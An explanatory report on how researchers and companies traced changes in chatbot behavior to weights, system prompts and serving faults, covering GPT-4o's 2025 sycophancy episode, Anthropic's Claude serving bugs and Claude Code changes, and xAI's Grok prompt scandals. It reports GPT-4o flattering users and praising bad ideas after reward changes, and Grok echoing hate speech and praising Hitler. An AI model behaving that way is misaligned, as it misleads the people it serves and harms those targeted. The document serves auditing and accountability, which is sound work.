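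Publicity also leads to more complaints. The 2023 paper seemed to confirm what many people already suspected, and it gave anyone who read about it a new reason to look for faults. The number of complaints posted could easily peak in July 2023, even though the paper compared snapshots from March and June.

News reports can lag much further behind. Desmarais wrote about ChatGPT's rightward shift on February 12, 2025, and Hedrih on March 28. Both headlines describe the shift as current, but the study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which already had snapshots in March 2023. The six-week gap between the articles reflects only when each outlet covered the study.

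Some real changes attract little attention. The interface did not show Opus 5's neutral days in September, and a user who asked one political question that week had nothing to compare the answer with.

A user's complaint is more useful if it includes the full prompt, the answer and the date, because researchers can then grade it as one observation from that day, along with their own. If later tests confirm that the behavior was new, the complaint also shows that the change had reached that user's account by the time they posted.

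## How companies traced behavior changes to their causes

Repeated tests can show that a service's expressed values changed in a certain week, but usually not why. The company that runs the service can find the cause more easily because it knows what it changed that week, can undo those changes one at a time, and can inspect at least some of the requests that went wrong. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all published explanations of changes that users had complained about. Each company chose what to disclose about its own failures, and outsiders could check only parts of these accounts.

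### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, ChatGPT began to flatter its users and encourage their impulsive plans. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". The model's name was still GPT-4o. OpenAI later gave this sequence of events:

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts rolling out a new version of GPT-4o |
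| Friday, April 25 | The rollout reaches everyone |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the behavior is wrong, and edits the system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | OpenAI publishes a short explanation |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes a longer one |

OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not proactively announce it, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Sam Altman posted on April 25 that the company had improved GPT-4o's "intelligence and personality". This made the date public but gave researchers no reason to test for flattery.

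The two repairs came less than a day apart. The emergency edit to the system prompt changed c in the formula for the chain, and the rollback changed p. Someone who tested ChatGPT on Saturday and again on Wednesday could have measured a large drop in flattery but could not have told how much each repair contributed.

In explaining the cause, OpenAI said that during reinforcement learning it scores the model's responses on several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. It tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

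In its "early assessment", OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. It believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The main signal scores an honest answer about the restaurant 1 point higher than a flattering one, and three new signals each score the flattering answer 0.4 points higher. With one new signal added, the honest answer still leads by 0.6 points, and with two it leads by 0.2. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training starts to push the model toward flattery. Testing each new signal separately would have found no problem, and removing any one of them from the finished update would have fixed it, so calling any single signal the cause would be misleading.

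OpenAI's explanations also changed over time. On April 29, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, its longer account attributed the problem to several changes. In November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, again identified a single cause: OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

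User feedback has a role in all three accounts, so it very likely contributed. But none of them reports retraining the model without the feedback signal and measuring its sycophancy, which would show how much the feedback contributed. The evidence that the update as a whole made ChatGPT more sycophantic is much stronger than the evidence about any single part of it.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before launch gave generally good results, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy, so the good results did not rule out a large increase in it.

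OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But the newspaper investigation, citing three employees, reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the formal test results did not include that discussion.

The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, but OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in math, science and coding. A researcher who uses that version as a baseline therefore measures the April increase in sycophancy but misses the earlier increase that spring.

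### A habit traced to one reward signal

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gave stronger evidence about a more trivial change. It explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. The company was not very concerned until GPT-5.4 used such words even more often.

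The first clue was that ChatGPT mentioned goblins mostly when using "Nerdy", a personality users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for playful language, so the prompt alone might have explained the difference.

OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, and found that the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to favor the creature versions in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. It also tracked mentions of creatures during training. These rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, which suggests that the habit had spread from the Nerdy personality to the model in general. In the formula, the weights (p) had changed for all users, while the prompt (c) had concentrated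 the goblin mentions among those using the Nerdy personality.

This is better evidence than OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, because it identifies a particular reward signal and shows the behavior growing during training. But OpenAI both removed that signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, so if a later model mentions goblins less often, it will be unclear which step mattered more.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude's servers

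In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the serving stack:

| Fault | Models and dates | Symptoms or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, August 5 to September 4 | Degraded answers |
| A bad setting corrupted the output | Opus 4 and 4.1, August 25–28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English text, errors in code |
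| Software dropped the likeliest token | Haiku 3.5, until September 4; probably also some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 requests | Failures that came and went on the same prompt |

The first fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first it affected about 0.8% of requests. On August 29 the company made a routine change to how it spread requests among servers, and the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour on August 31.

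Assignment to the wrong server was "sticky", meaning that a user's follow-up messages would probably go to the same server. Some users could therefore report a serious decline while others with the same model found none. If each request had separately had a 16% chance of going wrong, 97% of people who sent 20 requests would have had at least one bad answer. If assignment had been perfectly sticky, 16% of users would have reached only the wrong servers and the other 84% would have noticed no problem. The real pattern lay somewhere between these two cases.

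The second fault was a misconfiguration on Google's TPU chips, one of three kinds of hardware that run Claude. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as foreign characters in an English sentence, which made this fault easier to notice than the others.

The third bug was the hardest to find. Before sampling a token, the serving software discards the least likely ones, and Anthropic used a fast approximate search to find the most likely. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this search sometimes returned completely wrong results. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for a related rounding problem, which happened to hide the search bug. In late August 2025, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause, and this exposed the search bug. The bug could appear or disappear depending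 on which operations ran before or after the search, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

Such a bug could look like a change in values. Suppose a model starts its reply to the restaurant question with "Honestly" 75% of the time and "Congratulations" 25% of the time. If the software drops the more likely token, every reply starts with "Congratulations". The model would seem to have started flattering users, although its weights and instructions were unchanged. Anthropic didn't report any such effect.

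The mix of faults led users to make contradictory complaints. Around 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server, while on Google Cloud the first fault affected less than 0.0004% of requests. The other two faults did not affect outside platforms. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with recent infrastructure changes and did not immediately suspect the change it had made that day.

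Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the software developer Mike Hearn criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. He noted that the published test for the compiler bug only printed its outputs.

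Anthropic expanded its explanation as it investigated. *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident log, described two bugs on September 9 and mentioned unexplained complaints about Opus 4.1. On September 12, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models. The September 17 postmortem also covered the corrupted output, which had affected Opus 4.1 in August. Someone who read only the September 9 entry could have dismissed accurate complaints about Opus 4.1.

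Anthropic never reproduced the third fault on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution. A strange Sonnet 4 answer from the last days of August could therefore have come from any of the three faults or from chance.

The episode also weakens a common argument that a model can't have changed because its weights haven't. Jason Clinton of Anthropic made this argument in response to complaints about Claude 3, writing that every server loaded the same frozen weights file and ran the same software, and that the company saw nowhere that drift could happen (quoted in Willison, 2024). He may well have been right in April 2024, but the 2025 faults arose in the software and settings around the file.

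### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code users complained of a decline again in March and April 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which it published in late April, three changes to the product were responsible, and its API was unaffected. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, they overlapped like this:

| Dates (2026) | Changes in effect |
|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Lower default reasoning effort |
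| March 26 to April 6 | Lower effort and a bug that deleted earlier reasoning |
| April 7–9 | The deletion bug |
| April 10–15 | None of the three |
| April 16–20 | An instruction to keep answers short |

The boundaries are approximate, because fixes reach users only when they update the program. Each change also affected a different group of users. The first did not affect users who had chosen their own reasoning level, and the second did not affect those who never left a session idle. Anthropic started investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

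The first change lowered the default effort level from high to medium. Anthropic made it because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. The program displayed a message explaining the change, and later versions made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7.

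The second change was meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, then go back to keeping its reasoning. Because of a bug, it instead deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. Claude still had a record of its actions but progressively lost the reasoning behind them, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also prevented Claude Code from reusing stored computations, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits sooner.

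Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One changed how Anthropic's servers queued messages, but only for its own staff. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers could therefore run the version that customers had and still not see the bug. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

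A careful outside researcher could have missed this bug too. Tests of a model's values normally start each question in a fresh conversation, but this bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. To detect it, a test would have had to pause a session that long and then continue it.

The third change came on April 16, when Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more detail. The line was meant to shorten the output of Opus 4.7, a wordier model that launched the same day. Anyone who switched to Opus 4.7 that day got the new model and the new instruction together, and could easily have blamed the model for a decline in quality.

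### Removing one line at a time

Several weeks of internal tests had found no problem with the length instruction. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of tests and an ablation, in which engineers remove one component and measure what changes. For each line i of the system prompt, the calculation is

effect of line i = score with the full prompt − score without line i

In one evaluation, the instruction lowered results by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

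An ablation is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison because only one thing differs between the two conditions. Engineers can also test both conditions on the same day. Outsiders can use the same method if they have the full prompt and access to the model, but they often lack the prompt.

The result still needs some caution because Anthropic did not report how many answers it tested or the statistical uncertainty. If the 3% means three percentage points and the pass rate was around 70%, it would take about 1,900 independent answers from each version for a drop that size to equal two standard errors. Testing 20 lines on five evaluations gives 100 comparisons, of which about five would look significant at the 5% level by chance. But the drop appeared in both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

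Removing one line at a time can also miss causes that work together. If a prompt has two instructions to be brief, removing either one may change nothing because the other is still there, and both will look harmless. Anthropic wrote that the length instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so its effect might have been smaller in a different prompt. Testing every combination is rarely practical, because a 20-line prompt has more than a million combinations of lines, compared with 20 single removals.

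Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes "in full". But InfoQ (2026) reported complaints from Reddit users that Claude Code also handed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than people expected, and that only detailed logs showed it. The postmortem doesn't address this or the experiment with 40-line plans that ramoz had complained about in March. These omissions don't show that the three stated causes are wrong, but someone investigating a bad Claude Code session from that spring should consider other causes too.

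### Grok's system prompt incidents

xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X, where its replies are public. In 2025 xAI blamed system prompt instructions for three political scandals. All three concern expressed values, and they differ mainly in how much of the company's explanation outsiders could check.

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the instruction and said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI had removed it once users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

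Outsiders could check that the instruction matched the behavior, and Euronews (2025) found that Grok readily named Musk after the instruction was removed. But only xAI could know who had written the instruction and whether anyone had approved it.

In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. According to Neowin, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt on May 14 at about 3:15 AM PST. The company described the instruction but did not quote it or name the person responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised a stricter review process, a team to monitor Grok around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub.

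Anyone could compare the stated time with the timestamps on Grok's strange replies. But without the text of the instruction, nobody outside xAI could put it in a prompt to test whether it produced the behavior.

The July incident was more complicated because it involved several changes in less than a week. Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI added a public instruction over the July 4 weekend telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, whose release it had already planned.

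xAI's later explanation pointed to a different change. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, an update to Grok's code had accidentally brought back old instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, said that "multiple ablations" had identified three harmful lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like an engaging human. As a result, xAI said, Grok reinforced whatever views were already in the thread, including hate speech.

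This account is plausible because the timing fits and a bot that copies the tone of hateful posts would also look too compliant, which is how Musk had described it. But xAI published none of its ablation results, so readers can't tell how much each line contributed or whether the public instruction from the weekend made the behavior worse.

Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find the "not afraid to offend" line. xAI updated the collection by hand, so it could differ from what Grok was using. A later fix was easier to verify. Grok 4 had been searching the web for its own surname and finding the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI edited the prompt in response, and Willison (2025) linked to the public record of that edit.

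Even an incomplete history of system prompts has some value. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using system prompts that xAI had used at different times. This kind of test can show how the published prompts affect a model that is still available, but it can't show the effect of instructions xAI never published or how the retired Grok 3 would have answered.

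### Comparing the cases

The table counts from the first change to the company's first written account of a cause, leaving out posts by executives.

| Case | Time to an account | Main change | Published evidence | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | 5 days | Weights (p) | Favorable tests, rollback, "early assessment" of training | Values |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | 5 weeks | Serving stack (c) | Affected shares, dates and a detailed account of the bugs | Quality |
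| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | 7 weeks | Reasoning effort, harness and system prompt (c) | Dates, fixes and one ablation result | Quality |
| Grok, February 2025 | Unknown | System prompt (c) | Text of the instruction | Values |
| Grok, May 2025 | 1–2 days | System prompt (c) | Time of the change | Values |
| Grok, July 2025 | 4–5 days | System prompt (c) | Three blamed lines, no test results | Values |

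The companies explained changes in values much faster than changes in quality, probably because the changes in values were more noticeable, not because values are easier to monitor. A chatbot that praises Hitler in public attracts attention within hours, whereas users can mistake slightly worse code for bad luck. The subtler flattery of GPT-4o's March version remained in ChatGPT even after OpenAI said it had fixed the April problem, and the goblins took more than five months to explain. A small change in how often a model warns or refuses could go unexplained for just as long.

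The quality cases matter for values because the same components affect both. A 100-word limit on answers could reduce warnings just as the 40-line limit on plans could, and Kaplan's results suggest that a lower default effort might also change expressed values. Anthropic's postmortems cover effects on coding and general quality, not on values, so they don't rule out such changes.

Faults at Anthropic show why engineers need to test what customers are using. The company's staff had different experiments enabled than its customers did, and its standard evaluations did not cover the conditions that caused the faults. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that answer users. In 2026, it promised that more employees would use the public version of Claude Code.

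Some parts of these accounts deserve more trust than others. OpenAI had little to gain from admitting it overruled its testers' doubts, and Anthropic's dates and lists of affected models are specific enough to compare with answers users saved at the time. Statements about motive are much harder to check. Anthropic's claim that it never degrades its models on purpose and xAI's claim that an employee acted alone in February rest almost entirely on the companies' word.

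## Assigning a cause from outside the company

A company can undo its own changes one at a time. Outsiders, who can't do this, can often reach a model by two routes that differ in one part of the chain, send the same prompts through both, and compare the answers.

A difference found on a single day may have existed for months, so the comparison needs both routes on both dates:

effect = (application after − application before) − (API after − API before)

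A shift that affects both routes equally, such as a stricter grader, cancels out.

In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) collected data of this kind on Grok. They asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about migration from 0 to 100. Between late October and November 8–11, 2025, Grok 4's average rating on the web rose from 33 to 71, while its average through the API stayed at 25, so the effect is 38 points. Ratings of two control statements, one well established and one long refuted, stayed close to the correct ends of the scale, so Grok had not simply become worse at judging science.

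Scarso and colleagues write that they don't know why the change happened. On November 7 Elon Musk shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts, but that week xAI was also moving a growing share of its web traffic to early builds of Grok 4.1. Later that month, Grok's "Fast" models rated the same claim at 70–75 through the API, so a switch to a similar model on the website would explain the 71 without a new prompt.

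### Six comparisons

The comparison of application and API comes first because it divides the chain roughly in half. The others test smaller parts.

| Comparison | What a difference supports | What it cannot exclude | When it is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application and pinned API | A cause outside the pinned model, such as the prompt, harness or router | A different snapshot in the application | The model has no API, or nobody can match it to the application's model |
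| Alias and pinned snapshot | New weights behind the alias | Different serving settings for the two names | The company offers no dated name or has shut the old version down |
| Published system prompt and none | The prompt can move the behavior | Unpublished instructions, or a similar effect from any long text | The company publishes no prompt |
| One account and another | An experiment, a rollout or saved memory | Any one of these three | The researcher has only one account |
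| One host and another | The serving stack, or instructions the host adds | Different weights at the two hosts | Only one company serves the model |
| One reasoning setting and another | The amount of reasoning affects the behavior | That the company left its default alone | The service has only one setting |

Even a careful comparison of the application and the API changes several things at once. Wang and colleagues list nine layers between a prompt and its answer. They held some fixed and varied others, but they could not observe the serving stack. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compared answers to health questions and found that ChatGPT's answers were harder to read than the API's for GPT-5.4 but easier for GPT-5.3.

 

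Comparing an alias with a pinned snapshot can give a wrong picture of what application users experienced, because both run through the API. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed more through the API than in ChatGPT.

Accounts with memory turned off may differ very little. Wang and colleagues ran a social-bias test from three accounts per provider, and the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini accounts varied by at most 1.2 points. One ChatGPT account scored about three points below the other two, which could be chance. Memory makes a larger difference. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that stored user profiles were associated with increases in agreement of 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but with no significant change for GPT 5.1.

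Scarso and colleagues stopped using the gateway OpenRouter after its ratings differed from those of the companies' own APIs by up to 10 points. Comparing hosts can also help locate a fault. In August 2025, the misrouting that affected Anthropic's own service barely affected Claude on Google Cloud, so a difference between the two would have suggested a fault in the serving stack.

The effect of reasoning is easiest to isolate when both settings use the same weights, as Willison reported of Grok 4 Fast. Through the API, that model rated the ethnonationalist claim at 70 without reasoning and 54 with it, a 16-point difference that new weights can't explain.

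### Which system prompts are public

The prompt comparison requires the right text. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their deployed models. xAI had last updated its collection in December 2025, about six months before the review. The index found no such disclosure from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. There are partial exceptions, such as the base instructions for OpenAI's Codex, which Willison has quoted.

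Anthropic's collection is the most useful because it includes dated older versions, but it omits some prompts, including the versions used with web search. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, adds that the prompts for Claude Code and Cowork are missing. The collection also lacks the tool descriptions he looked for and, apparently, blocks of instructions for memory, file creation and ending abusive conversations. Willison learned about those blocks by asking Claude, whose answer is weak evidence, though it fits Anthropic's own description.

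The dated versions make some changes much easier to study than others. On January 18, 2026, Anthropic published a new prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 without releasing a new model, so a researcher could run the same snapshot with the old prompt and the new one. Fable 5.1 was released with both new weights and a new prompt, which asks for brief disclaimers and caveats. If Fable 5.1 gives fewer warnings than Fable 5, the weights or the prompt could be the cause.

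Outsiders can also blame the wrong cause when the published prompt is incomplete. Willison first guessed that two lines in xAI's published prompt had caused Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, but xAI then blamed different lines, including one it had not published.

When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated prompts to API requests, the small average effect hid large differences between systems. The table shows how often each system sided with the poster both times in the paired disputes:

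| System | API | API with prompt | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 15% | 27% | 24% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 32% | 44% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 12% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14% | 44% | 33% |

The prompt brought the API's rate close to the application's only for GPT 5.4 Thinking. It moved the rate in the wrong direction for Claude Opus 4.6 and overshot by 11 points for Gemini. These failures don't show that the real prompts had little effect, because the circulated texts may have been out of date or incomplete.

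### An invented case

Suppose a researcher finds that a chat application agrees with users' false claims 12% of the time in May and 20% in June. The company published a new system prompt between the two tests. Through the API, a pinned snapshot from before May agrees 12% of the time in both months. When the researcher adds the new prompt to the API requests, the snapshot's rate rises to 19%.

The researcher used the same questions and grader on both routes, so a change in either should have moved the API rate too. Because that rate held steady, such a change is an unlikely cause. The 19% result shows that the new prompt can produce nearly the whole rise without new weights or a router. With 1,000 independent answers in each condition, the remaining one-point gap is well within chance, while the seven-point rise on the API with the new prompt is more than four standard errors.

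The prompt is therefore the best-supported cause. No other component the researcher tested moves the rate, and the timing fits. But several findings could overturn this conclusion:

- The old prompt also produces 19% on the API. The edit would then have made no difference there, and something else must have changed in the application.
- Daily records show that the application's rate rose before the new prompt went live.
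- The company also changed the application's snapshot in June, and the new snapshot agrees 20% of the time with the old prompt.
- The company restores the old prompt, changes nothing else, and the application stays at 20%.

The researcher can check the old prompt immediately and should do so before publishing. A neutral text of the same length is also worth testing. If it produces 19% too, the prompt may still be responsible, but its length would matter more than its instructions.

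A prompt can also have a different effect on the API than in the application. When Wang and colleagues added a prompt to GPT 5.3 Instant on the API, its accuracy on a sentence-completion test fell from 88% to 63%. The application, which presumably has a similar prompt, scored 91%. The 19% result shows what effect the prompt can have on the API, and the researcher has to infer that it has the same effect in the application.

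### When there is no single cause

Now suppose that the company changed both the weights and the prompt, and that a researcher can test every combination:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 12% | 12% |
| New weights | 12% | 20% |

Neither change has any effect alone. The interaction, the part of the effect that appears only when both changes are present, is 20 − 12 − 12 + 12 = 8 points, which is the entire rise.

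If the prompt arrives on Monday and the weights on Thursday, the rate jumps on Thursday and the weights seem responsible for all eight points, whereas the prompt seems responsible if the order is reversed. Removing either change brings the rate back to 12%, so a test that undoes one change at a time would credit each with eight points, or 16 in total, although the rate rose by only eight. Assigning four points to each is a convention for sharing credit, and it wrongly suggests that either change alone would have raised the rate to 16%.

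The new weights and the new prompt together raised the rate. The GPT-4o update and the length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code were real cases of combined changes. The developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quoted, similarly argued that a small prompt edit could not push other companies' models into output as extreme as Grok's, so even if the edit triggered that output, xAI's looser approach to safety must have contributed.

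Companies probably often change a model and its prompt at the same time, because they adapt prompts to models. Anthropic, for example, tunes Claude Code for each new model before releasing the model. Outsiders can rarely test all four pairings of old and new model with old and new prompt, because they need both snapshots and both prompts.

### Different causes with identical answers

Collecting more answers would not solve this problem. In the formula for the chain, changes in r, p and c can produce not only the same average but also the same probability for every answer. Suppose model A answers every request at first, so users see p_A(y | x, c). Three different changes could then produce the same new distribution of answers, q(y | x):

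- A new router share: the company sends half of all requests to model B, so q(y | x) = ½ p_A(y | x, c) + ½ p_B(y | x, c).
- New weights: the company replaces A with a model A′ for which p_A′(y | x, c) = q(y | x).
- A new prompt: the company changes the conditions to c′, and p_A(y | x, c′) = q(y | x).

If A agrees with false claims 12% of the time and B 28%, each change produces a rate of 20%, so any set of separate answers is equally likely under each explanation. With a million answers, we could estimate q very precisely but would still have no reason to prefer one cause.

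Exact matches are unlikely in practice, especially for a prompt, but a close match is enough to defeat a test that records only whether the model agreed. Recording more can help. A router might leave two distinct writing styles in the answers, or keep each account on one model. More answers of the same kind won't help, but changing one component while holding the others fixed will:

| Explanation | Old model, old prompt | Old model, new prompt | Newly used model, old prompt |
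|---|---|---|---|
| New router share | 12% | 12% | 28% (model B) |
| New weights | 12% | 12% | 20% (model A′) |
| New prompt | 12% | 20% | No new model |

With these comparisons, a researcher can distinguish between explanations that can't be told apart from the application's answers alone. If the company offers neither a pinned model nor a published prompt, the researcher can't rule out any of the three.

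### Whether the company meant it

Finding which component changed doesn't show that the company intended the result. Anthropic's length limit, for example, reduced coding quality as a side effect. In the invented case, the company might have wanted a warmer tone and failed to test whether warmth would make the model agree with false claims.

The text of a prompt is sometimes good evidence of intent. In its Codex instructions for GPT-5.5, OpenAI told the model never to talk about goblins unless they were clearly relevant, so it evidently wanted the model to mention them less. The reason for an instruction is harder to establish. Willison noticed that Anthropic's new rules against reproducing song lyrics appeared within days of news that music publishers were suing the company, and he doubted that the timing was a coincidence. He may well be right, but the prompt doesn't include the reason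 for the rules.

Deleted lines are even harder to interpret. According to an automated summary that Willison published, the Fable 5.1 prompt dropped rules against encouraging users to keep talking. Anthropic might have wanted longer conversations, or might have found the rules unnecessary for the new model.

A company's dated behavior specifications describe how its models should act, so they help show what it was aiming for. The Future of Life Institute found detailed ones at only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's has six dated versions from May 2024 to December 2025. If the version in force included an instruction to correct false claims, a rise in agreement was probably unintended. But a specification records a general aim, and the team that made a particular change may have had a different one.

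The most direct evidence would be the internal request for the change, the definition of any new reward signal, and the test results that managers saw before approving the release. If those results showed the rise to 20% and the company launched anyway, it at least accepted the effect. These records should also identify who made the decision, which matters when a company says, as xAI did in February 2025, that an employee acted without approval.

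### How strongly to word a conclusion

Each wording below requires more evidence than the one above it:

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "The answers changed." | A difference too large for chance, on the same prompts |
| "The service changed." | Also, the researcher's grader, settings and account stayed the same |
| "The change coincided with X." | Also, dates for both that match closely |
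| "X can produce a change of this size." | A test that adds X to a fixed model and gets a similar shift |
| "X is the best-supported cause." | Also, the timing fits and no tested alternative produces the shift |
| "X caused the change." | Also, the old version of X does not produce the shift, and removing only X from the affected service reverses it |

When two changes work only together, X has to name both. A statement about intent needs its own evidence at every level.

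The evidence in the invented case is enough to name a "best-supported cause". Saying "caused" would require the old-prompt test and a reversal in the application, which usually only the company can carry out. The evidence about Grok's website in November 2025 supports a weaker statement, that the service changed at about the time of a reported prompt update and during the rollout of a new model.

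## Keeping records and disclosing changes

To support a claim such as "the service changed," a researcher needs details recorded during the test. Providers repoint aliases and shut down snapshots, so those details often can't be recovered a few months later.

### The researcher's record

The record needs one entry per answer. In this invented example, a researcher sends a medical ethics question to Claude Fable 5.1 through Anthropic's API, with Opus 5 set as the fallback:

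| Field | Entry | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Requested model | claude-fable-5-1 | Which model did the researcher mean to test? |
| Returned model | claude-opus-5 | Which model answered? |
| Fallback notices | One: Fable 5.1, then Opus 5 | Did a classifier cause a switch? |
| Provider | Anthropic's own API, no gateway | Could a host or reseller explain the result? |
| Time | December 2, 2026, 14:07:31 UTC | When did the behavior change? |
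| Account | Organization A, pay-as-you-go, US | Could an experiment or rollout explain it? |
| Client version | Test script 12, API version 2026-10-21 | Did the researcher's own software change? |
| Settings | High effort, no tools, no streaming, default sampling | Can someone repeat the test? |
| Full prompt | No system prompt; question 17, wording 3, full text stored | Can someone repeat the test? |
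| Raw answer | Complete response, unedited | Can someone regrade it? |
| Grader | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, run locally, scoring rules 2 | Did the scoring change instead of the model? |

A researcher who kept only the requested name would count this answer as Fable 5.1's. The recorded time needs a time zone because companies often announce changes in their own time zones. For example, xAI dated Grok's faulty update to about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, 2025, which was already July 8 in UTC.

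The API version can determine whether anyone can repeat a test. According to Anthropic's deprecation page, API version 2026-10-21 no longer accepts a temperature setting for any model. Earlier versions still accept one for models older than Claude 4.7. Someone who tested Opus 4.6 at temperature zero can therefore repeat the test only through an older API version.

For a chat application, the entry should also include the menu choices, memory setting and on-screen labels. If the system prompt is unknown, as it usually is, the researcher should write "unknown" instead of leaving the field empty. An empty fallback field is also unhelpful, because it could mean either that no fallback occurred or that nobody checked.

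Storing answers costs little, since a thousand answers of 500 words each take up about three megabytes. The researcher should keep a copy outside the provider's own tools, because providers retire tools as well as models. OpenAI, for example, set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its Evals dashboard, where developers could run and store tests.

### How often studies report the version

Most published studies leave out the exact model version. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing published since 2018. Only 14% of the 56,359 mentions of closed models named an exact snapshot. A language model extracted the names, and a hand check of 425 of them found that 94.6% were accurate, so extraction errors can't explain the low figure.

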